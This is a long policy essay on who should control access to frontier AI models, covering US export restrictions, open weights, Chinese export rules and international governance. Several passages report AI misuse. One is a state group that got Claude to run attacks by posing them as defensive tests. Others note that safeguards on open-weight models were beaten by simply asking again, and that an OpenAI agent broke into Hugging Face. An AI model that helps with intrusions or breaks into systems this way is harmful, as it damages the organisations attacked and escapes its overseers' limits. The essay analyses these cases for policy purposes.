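Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, make the strongest security case for giving allies a say. The United States restricted Mythos 5 because the model is good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A British power company needs the same capabilities to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. Attackers can use open-weight models or sign up for an ordinary account under a false identity. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organisations by presenting the attacks as defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. An order like June's can therefore leave an ally's defenders without good AI even though attackers have it.

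How bad this would be depends on how good a substitute attackers can find for the best closed models. British and American testers tried the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. So in July, restricting access to the best models still denied attackers a valuable capability. It also denied that capability to defenders, and an attacker who got past the restriction would have had a considerable advantage over them.

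Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a country with little money would get more protection from fixing these than from training a model. So the danger they describe lies mostly in the next few years, but it is growing quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65.

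They want the United States and China to publish the criteria and procedure for any restriction. They also want AI companies to build schemes that keep allied cyber agencies, hospitals, power companies and similar organisations connected even when everyone else loses access. Lutnick did roughly the opposite for allies when he partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, since nearly all the organisations on his list were American.

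They advise dependent countries to plan for losing access to AI as they would for losing gas supplies. An important public service should have at least two AI suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. It should also keep a copy of an open-weight model on computers in its own country and practise switching to it. Governments should negotiate for advance notice, consultation, exemptions for allies, and compensation or some other remedy if a supplier state breaks its commitments.

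For allied governments, these measures would satisfy much of the international claim. They would do much less for Kenya, which has little to offer in return and would not be high on anyone's list of allies. Even if a rule exempted twenty friendly countries, a small group would still decide for all the others.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy provides an early natural experiment on losing access to AI. Around 1 April 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service came back about four weeks later. Italians lost the tool suddenly while their neighbours kept it, so researchers could compare how work changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects all the countries equally, such as Easter.

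*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers the first four working days after Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. It uses data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced Italian programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones did more, and on the first two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce any visible work. ChatGPT was often wrong about code at the time, and beginners may have been wasting time on its mistakes.

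Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period in *Beyond Code* and found that Italy's ChatGPT ban did harm. They compared Italy with France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 GitHub users from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, they spent 9.6 percent more effort reviewing and discussing one another's work. This study is better evidence of what a country loses than one covering four days, because software projects take weeks and four days can easily be unusual.

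The damage extended beyond programmers. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that during the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between share buying and selling prices also widened, a sign that investors were less sure of the shares' value. WashU, where Bertomeu teaches, reported that shares in the Italian industries most exposed to AI returned 8.7 percent less than comparable shares during the ban. That figure comes from an early version of the research, and a fall in share prices partly reflects investors' fears about what would happen next.

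Italians could also get around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, found a rise in Italian searches for VPNs. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, stayed available, so a complete loss of AI would presumably have hurt more.

The June order created a natural experiment. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days on sale with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best model. The study measured how often projects accepted the programmers' proposed code changes within a week. Before the shutdown, 82 percent of the Fable users' changes listed Fable as the model that had helped. During the shutdown, under 1 percent did, and three-quarters listed Opus 4.8.

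Access to Fable raised the acceptance rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The Fable users also proposed about as many changes per day during the shutdown as before it.

This is decent evidence that losing the best model for less than three weeks does little harm to ordinary programming when the second best is still available. But the test could hardly have found a large benefit, because projects were already accepting about 93 percent of these programmers' changes. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 percent of the accepted ones had been approved by the same programmer who wrote them. Hua also did not separate foreign users from American ones, or measure how well people defended hospitals against hackers.

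The studies suggest that a country would suffer much more from losing all its AI tools than from losing the newest model. It also matters for the international claim that Italians had a say in the 2023 ban. Italy's own authority imposed it under a European law that Italy had helped to make, and Italians who disliked it could complain to people they had elected. Programmers in Milan had no part in the decision that cut off their access to Fable in June 2026.

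### Building, switching, bargaining or accepting

A country without frontier AI could build its own, buy from a rival, bargain for better terms, or accept its dependence. Most governments are trying some mix of these.

Many countries can afford to build a model that matches last year's best, but not to keep up with the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, and that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. Suppose a frontier training run costs $800 million today. If both trends continue, in two years a country could match today's model for about $100 million, even without cheaper chips, but a new frontier model would cost about $4.6 billion. The country would also need a cluster to train it on, and one with 100,000 chips costs $3 billion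 to $5 billion.

Even the richest programmes still depend on other countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski's figures show.

| Programme | Money | What it pays for | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Open-weight Falcon models and a very large data centre campus | American chips, with conditions on their use |
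| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | Data centres and Arabic-language models | American technology, under American rules |
| European Union | €200 billion target | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | The chips |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion | Twenty times as much public computing power by 2030 | The most capable models |

Announcements can also exaggerate what a country has built. A day or two after the June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government released its own AI model. *A week that said a lot about where AI is going*, by emot, reports that the model was a blend of two existing models with no original training. People had downloaded it more than 110,000 times before its makers acknowledged the blend and said they had uploaded the wrong file.

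Some experts doubt that Europe should join the race. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that if the gap is a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost. She would prefer smaller models that need less electricity, and alliances with like-minded countries. Hua's results support her view for everyday programming, but the gap in hacking is much wider than a few points.

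In practice, buying from a rival usually means using Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output (a token is roughly a word or part of one), while Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

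Chinese companies quickly made use of the June order. Z.ai released a new open-weight model the next day and wrote that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30 percent on the Monday. But Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, the routing service, had been climbing since late 2024, and the four most-used models there were already Chinese in the week that ended with the order. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the ban sent European and Asian customers to other suppliers. The ban probably gave some of them another reason to switch, but lower prices had been attracting them for over a year.

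Switching suppliers may also replace one dependence with another. Fortune (2026) reports that Western firms worry about their reputations and about Washington banning American companies from using Chinese models. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing the next generation of models. A ministry that has saved a copy of today's model can keep using it only if it has enough computing power. Kimi K3's maker recommends at least 64 AI chips to run that model.

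Some countries can bargain because the United States needs things from them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, backed by credible trade threats. The Emirates got a framework for American chips and a huge data centre, and accepted limits on working with China in return.

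This gives Europe some power, but less than it appears. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* explains that Washington can restrict where ASML's machines go because they contain American technology. It also reports that the United States has 74.5 percent of the performance of the large AI chip clusters researchers have been able to measure, while China has 14.1 percent and the whole European Union 4.8 percent. A country such as Malawi has almost nothing to bargain with.

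Depending on American AI can be sensible if a country has a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computers able to run open-weight models for government and essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of building a frontier model, and the country would still use the better American models most of the time.

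Such insurance protects public services, but it doesn't by itself give citizens a say. A national model also lets the country's own government cut off access. In a democracy, a hospital that loses access can at least complain to a minister who answers to voters. In a dictatorship, a national model could leave critics worse off than a foreign service that their rulers couldn't control.

### Britain and the bomb

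The United States has cut a close ally off from a strategic technology before. British and American scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper, this gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb.

In August 1946, the United States adopted the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement with Britain when they voted. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. A year later, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the weapon and got only a limited exchange of information in return.

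Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952, and tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. That same year, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, which frightened the US government into wanting more help from its allies. Congress amended the law, and in July 1958 the American and British governments signed an agreement to share nuclear technology again, twelve years after Britain was shut out.

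Supporters of sovereign AI can take some encouragement from Britain, which regained American cooperation after showing that it could build a bomb alone. But it did not stay independent for long. Since the 1960s, its nuclear submarines have carried American-designed missiles. Britain got a much better deal with the United States by having the bomb, but the British public had no part in the decision to build it.

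The parallel with AI fails in several ways. Britain already knew much of what it needed because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were built. Very few countries have a team that has trained a frontier model. The others might be able to hire one, since Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. The French AI and Digital Council sees the restrictions on foreign staff as a chance to attract some of these workers.

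An AI model also loses its value faster than a bomb does. Britain's 1952 design could still destroy a city in 1960, while a model from 2026 may be of little use against the hackers of 2028. A country that took six years to match today's best models would still be far behind the newest ones.

AI is also part of ordinary life, which plutonium was not in 1946. British hospitals, for example, may soon need AI to keep their records safe. But exclusion is less complete now than it was for Britain, which could not get a comparable bomb from anyone else. An excluded country today can download a free Chinese model that is nearly as good.

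An excluded country might also lose the right to build the technology itself, as Britain did. Under the treaty against superintelligence that Scher and colleagues drafted, members could not train models above a fixed limit, and might have to stop non-members from doing so. Those restrictions could be reasonable to prevent a catastrophe, but they would make a seat on the treaty's council much more valuable, because a country without one could no longer gain a say by building advanced AI.

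Satellite navigation is a closer comparison to advanced AI than nuclear weapons are, because millions of people use it every day. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly countries will pay for a duplicate when they can't fully trust a promise of access. However, a frontier model needs a successor within months, whereas a navigation system needs only occasional replacement satellites.

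### A seat for every nation

The United Nations has proposed giving every country a say in governing AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or by a few billionaires. According to TRT World, he asked technology companies to support a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in poorer countries.

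In Shanghai in July, Guterres said that "all of humanity" must shape the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. These are different promises, because a seat for every nation gives Tuvalu's government, with about 10,000 people, the same formal place as India's, with over 1.4 billion. It also gives a dissident in Belarus a representative he did not choose. Even so, for a health minister in Nairobi, a seat would be better than learning about an export order from the news.

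The UN has set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. All 193 member states established it, and it published its first assessment on 1 July, according to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva later that month, and governments, scientists and civil society groups took part. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups.

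The Panel can tell a small country what a new model can do, so the country doesn't have to trust the company that sells the model or the government that restricts it. This helps the country bargain. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can overrule an export order or decide who gets a model. Finlay describes the Dialogue as a way to turn the Panel's evidence into direction for policymakers, but policymakers can ignore it.

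People outside government can speak at these meetings, but they may have little influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows UN and other international talks on AI up to mid-2025. It finds that states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry it out, even though the talks often look like partnerships between equals, with companies and campaigners in the room. On this evidence, the UN's approach goes some way toward meeting the international claim but does very little for the plural claim, that parties other than governments should have a formal role. It leaves the domestic claim to each member state.

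The fund might reach people more directly, by paying for training, data and computing power. When Guterres spoke in Shanghai, he had not yet presented his recommendations for it. Even at its full size of $3 billion, the fund would be small. If a basic national facility for running AI models costs $100 million, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range, the fund would pay for 30 of them and have nothing left for engineers or electricity. The United Arab Emirates alone has spent about fifty times the fund's full size. Money from the fund would not give a country permission to use Mythos.

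When Europeans ask for a say over AI, they often mean a say for their governments. In *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, Riso (2026) argues that European policymakers should not leave decisions about AI to companies and governments beyond Europe's control. Riso also cites surveys by Eurofound, an EU agency, that found declining trust in national institutions since the pandemic. Europeans who distrust their own government may not feel much better represented when it gains a say in those decisions.

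### China's offer

China presents itself as the country that will share AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and suggested basing it in Shanghai. A year later, President Xi Jinping called for a fair system of global AI governance that would help poorer countries strengthen their own technology. The Dublin-based sociologist Edemilson Paraná summarises Xi's position in *Ai for the common good* (2026), a column in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He calls these principles an important basis for dialogue, but gives no terms, such as which models China would share, for how long, or who could object if it stopped.

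China makes a more convincing case by publishing model weights than by giving speeches. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it without permission from Beijing or Washington. The American model on offer in the summer of 2026 was better, but officials could withdraw it in an evening. A country can reasonably prefer the slightly worse model because nobody can take it away.

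The hospital still has no say in which models are released next. Chinese companies decide which weights to publish, and their government could forbid it. Kenyans cannot vote on either decision, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. If Li's organisation gave every member state an equal vote over shared models, it would go further towards meeting the international claim than anything the United States has proposed. Its members would still be governments, though, and many of them would not answer to voters.

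Paraná's own proposal goes further than Xi's. Public, cooperative or regional bodies would support some of the computing power, data and general-purpose models, with public oversight, and private companies would still operate alongside them. For example, a cooperative of hospitals in East Africa could run a model for its members and let them vote on who else may use it. This would give some of the people who depend on AI a say, but only over the models the cooperative could get.

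## Would publishing model weights take the decision away from governments?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can decide who gets that model, including the company and its government. Nobody can recall the copies, so no official can later take the model away from a hospital, for example. Publishing weights is therefore the most direct way to prevent sole government control. But a government can still stop its companies from publishing their next model, and it can limit who gets the chips needed to run published models.

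### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, while American officials were still writing their framework for reviewing frontier models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July.

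Moonshot attached a licence to Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that people may use, modify and pass on the model, but some businesses that host it for customers need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A hospital that runs it only for its own staff does not need one. Moonshot could sue a cloud company that broke these terms, but the licence would do little to deter a criminal.

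### The case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks the world is safer when many people have many different AIs. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites a 1501 papal bull in which Alexander VI demanded full control over printing presses because they could spread serious evils. The Church had reason to fear them, since Luther soon used the press to circulate his theses across Germany. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after reaching America and reading uncensored books.

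Naam argues that defenders such as hospitals need access to advanced models so they can search their own software for flaws. He also wants people to check AIs against rival AIs. For example, an auditor could use a competitor's model to look for evidence that a company has trained its model to favour its owner. Naam expects defence to have the advantage in the long run but thinks break-ins will get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly. He adds that many of today's attackers jailbreak closed commercial models instead of downloading open ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe, although a company can at least shut down an attacker's account.

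In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want a single, tightly controlled AI. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. A reader replied under the essay that diversity isn't always good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example. Whether that comparison works probably depends on the ability in question, because a model that translates contracts resembles a printing press much more than a model that can design a virus does.

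When asked what would change his mind, Naam said he would need to believe that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is narrow, since someone who thinks a model could help twenty people start a pandemic, but doubts that any model could wipe out humanity alone, would want restrictions long before Naam would.

Much of his argument holds even without open weights. He says that competition between several closed developers is much less risky than control by one laboratory, and that open weights reduce the risk further. Someone could agree with him about monopoly and still want the few most dangerous models to stay closed, as long as no single office decides who can use them.

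Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar conclusions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which try to limit who can get powerful AI, because such limits become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and because they leave everyone relying on a few suppliers. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and web browsers.

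For a hospital, resilience might mean newer software, tested backups and staff who know what to do when the computers fail. These help no matter which model an attacker used, or if he used none. But resilience works best when the damage is reversible. A backup can restore stolen or scrambled records, while faster vaccines would still come too late for some people who caught an engineered virus. A government can also pay for resilience while restricting a few models.

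### Can defenders repair flaws in time?

The case for restriction starts from the fact that developers cannot take back published weights or watch for their misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the British testers' hacking tasks, but they got past this by asking a few more times. CAISI (2026) reported that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks either. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export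 ban*.

Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. They may both be right, since Hugging Face employs many AI engineers and most hospitals employ none.

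An experiment with the Firefox browser shows how little time defenders can have. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before the updated browser reaches users, so anybody who reads a repair can work out the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which researchers had GLM-5.3 work out flaws this way. The model produced working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found and repaired these flaws, but attackers could still have exploited them before users received the update.

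The same race happens more slowly when officials or companies hold back a model. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in widely used software today. An open model that can find the same flaw will appear some months later, and anyone who hasn't installed the repair by then is exposed. The repair times below are invented.

| Who has to install the repair | Time needed | Months exposed if an open model arrives after 3 months | Months exposed if it arrives after 7 months |
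|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| A hospital | 5 months | 2 | 0 |
| A power station with old equipment | 12 months | 9 | 5 |

A longer delay protects the hospital completely and the power station only partly. It also helps only defenders who can use the extra time. If the hospital runs its own unusual records system and has to wait four months for permission to use the closed model, it needs nine months in all, so a seven-month delay leaves it exposed for two. The argument for holding back a dangerous model is therefore also an argument for giving defenders access quickly, which a small list of trusted partners may not do.

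### Good now, perhaps bad later

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from people thinking about different periods. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguished these periods before large language models existed. It used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research promptly, so its analysis applies only roughly to published weights.

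He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. Software is a non-rival good, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so giving it away lets more people benefit at very little cost.

Bostrom found the medium term harder to judge. A company that can't keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and may invest less in research. But good researchers like to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputations, and laboratories that share results waste less effort repeating one another's work. He thought the overall effect on the speed of progress could go either way. Even if progress slowed a little, people might still be better off because they would get existing software cheaply.

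Bostrom's long-term worry was competition. If everyone shares code and scientific results around the time that very advanced AI arrives, the leading developers will be close together. A developer that stops to test its system may then lose the race to one that doesn't. A company that spends one month on safety work gives up a ninth of a nine-month lead, but a third of a three-month lead. He thought openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was plausibly good in every period.

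He added that the answer may depend on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to accept some risk to get AI's benefits soon than someone who gives equal weight to all future generations. Publishing a model that is several months behind the newest one narrows the gap between competing developers less than publishing the newest one would.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

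Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the date when the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index of hacking ability alone. The newest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dates from 3 December and gives the gap in days.

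| Date in 2026 | Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December | Benchmark scores | 93 days | Raschka |

The 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 5 November. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

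Real gaps may be larger than these general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May, compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's figure would give about six months. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and if a host runs a model badly, the gap looks wider than it is.

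The gap also changes quickly. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the new model had cut it from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. By November, American companies had widened their lead again, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it might grow to nine months. On one broad index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

Hacking ability is the hardest to measure. In the joint test in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, had reached step 11. K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the test with 41 browser flaws. Three months later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists its ExploitBench score as 74.7, against 100 for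 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Different testers may have used different settings, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. It is still surprising, because Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot had scaled down the new model's offensive abilities.

As long as somebody keeps publishing model weights, keeping people away from a frontier model denies them its abilities for only three to nine months. That is long enough for the 30-day preview in the American framework, but a refusal meant to be permanent would stop working once an open model caught up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of six or seven months would bring an open model of similar hacking ability by October or November. It may take longer, since Mythos was well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Once such a model is published, a foreign hospital that couldn't get Mythos and the people who want to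 attack that hospital will both be able to download it.

### What governments still control

TechRadar's *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers*, by a co-founder of the open-source AI company Sentient, predicts that open-source AI "will win regardless of what any government decides". That seems too confident, because most of the best open-weight models come from companies in China, and the Chinese government could stop them from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could. He suggests that Beijing held back partly because Chinese companies trail American ones. If a new ability is disastrous, the Americans will probably encounter it first, giving Chinese officials time to block the next release.

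In October 2026, Beijing took a step in that direction. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
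- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights)
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover almost any successful model, since ranking bodies often disagree. Reports differ on whether the rule applies only to models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety.

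The draft is less strict than it sounds. It exempts technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports could get licences automatically. In that case, officials would mostly learn about releases instead of stopping them. But the government could later stop granting licences automatically. The consultation ended on 15 November, and the rule was still a proposal two days later.

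China's plan is nearly the reverse of the American order of June. Lutnick cut foreigners off from hosted models. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese draft would instead restrict weights and leave hosted access alone. A foreign company could keep using a large Chinese model through an app or API, but the host could cut it off.

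Chinese developers have already become more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft rule may not explain Alibaba's decision. The company had also kept an earlier Qwen model closed, and Webster thinks the most likely explanation was commercial, because Alibaba has a huge cloud business that earns money when customers use its servers.

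Some Chinese scholars want a permanent tiered system for governing open-source AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish anything that bears directly on national security. A government could use such a system to prevent catastrophes, but it would also decide alone what the rest of the world may download.

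The United States has less power over weights that have already been published. Cheung and Wang point out that even the Biden-era rule on weights did not cover published models, and that the government currently has no legal way to control them. It can still try to discourage their use. In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. One likely target was Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service.

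American officials have more influence through chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only five percent of America's computing power. After Washington tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases. A government can therefore widen the gap between open and closed models without regulating the weights themselves. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which would weaken this influence over time, but it takes about four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

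### Free weights and expensive chips

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. ITHome gives its size as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if each number is stored less precisely. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need 18 of them just to hold the smaller version, at a cost of about $560,000 in 2025 prices. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for K3, which would cost around $2 million if they were H100s, not counting electricity or engineers.

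Even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people can't run the models on a threatening scale, and the one country that can, the United States, already has better models.

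Small users can wait until advanced AI runs on their own hardware, or rent access to an open-weight model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition between these hosts pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A clinic could use the cheaper model to test its own defences.

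A clinic that rents can still lose its host, but it can move to another host that runs the same model, perhaps in another country. It is much less dependent than a customer of Fable 5 was in June.

Renting doesn't make the clinic as powerful as an intelligence agency, though. The clinic may run one copy of a model for an afternoon, while the agency runs thousands of copies for months and retrains them on its own secret data. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2016 that free software could reduce inequality among people who had the hardware and skill to use it. Open weights stop a government from choosing who may have a model, but the largest owners of computing power can still get the most out of it.

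### Open-weight developers and the American framework

The White House seems to have exempted American open-weight models from its review, at least for now, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarised American press reports citing people familiar with the framework, who said that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government for voluntary testing. Open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

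This is odd if the purpose is safety, because officials would test the models that a company can still repair or withdraw and skip the ones that nobody can recall. It makes more sense while American open-weight models are well behind the frontier, because an attacker can already get similar abilities elsewhere. That reason would disappear if an American company published the weights of a frontier model.

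A developer that publishes model weights would need to know the rules before release, because it couldn't fix the model afterward. But the White House showed its unpublished framework mainly to large companies. Stan reports that a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for the text in September, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

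The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger now is a government that favours closed models over open ones. Cato, an American think tank that favours limited government, thinks open models make it harder for officials to interfere with people's access to information. This is true of models that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't address the British testers' worry about what happens when an open model becomes very good at hacking.

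The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a compromise with the leading AI companies, which want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Defenders would have time to make repairs, and a hospital abroad would know roughly when it could download a good American model that no official could later switch off. The evaluators would still decide whether a model was safe enough to publish, so who appointed them would matter a great deal.

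## Who else could share in the decision, and how?

Even if companies keep publishing the weights of some models, someone still has to decide who gets the more advanced closed ones. The proposals for sharing that decision differ mainly in whom they would add: judges and outside testers, allied governments, shareholders, or citizens picked at random. Several were written about who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they cover ownership in more detail than questions of access, such as which hospital gets a model first.

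### Outside testers and a judge

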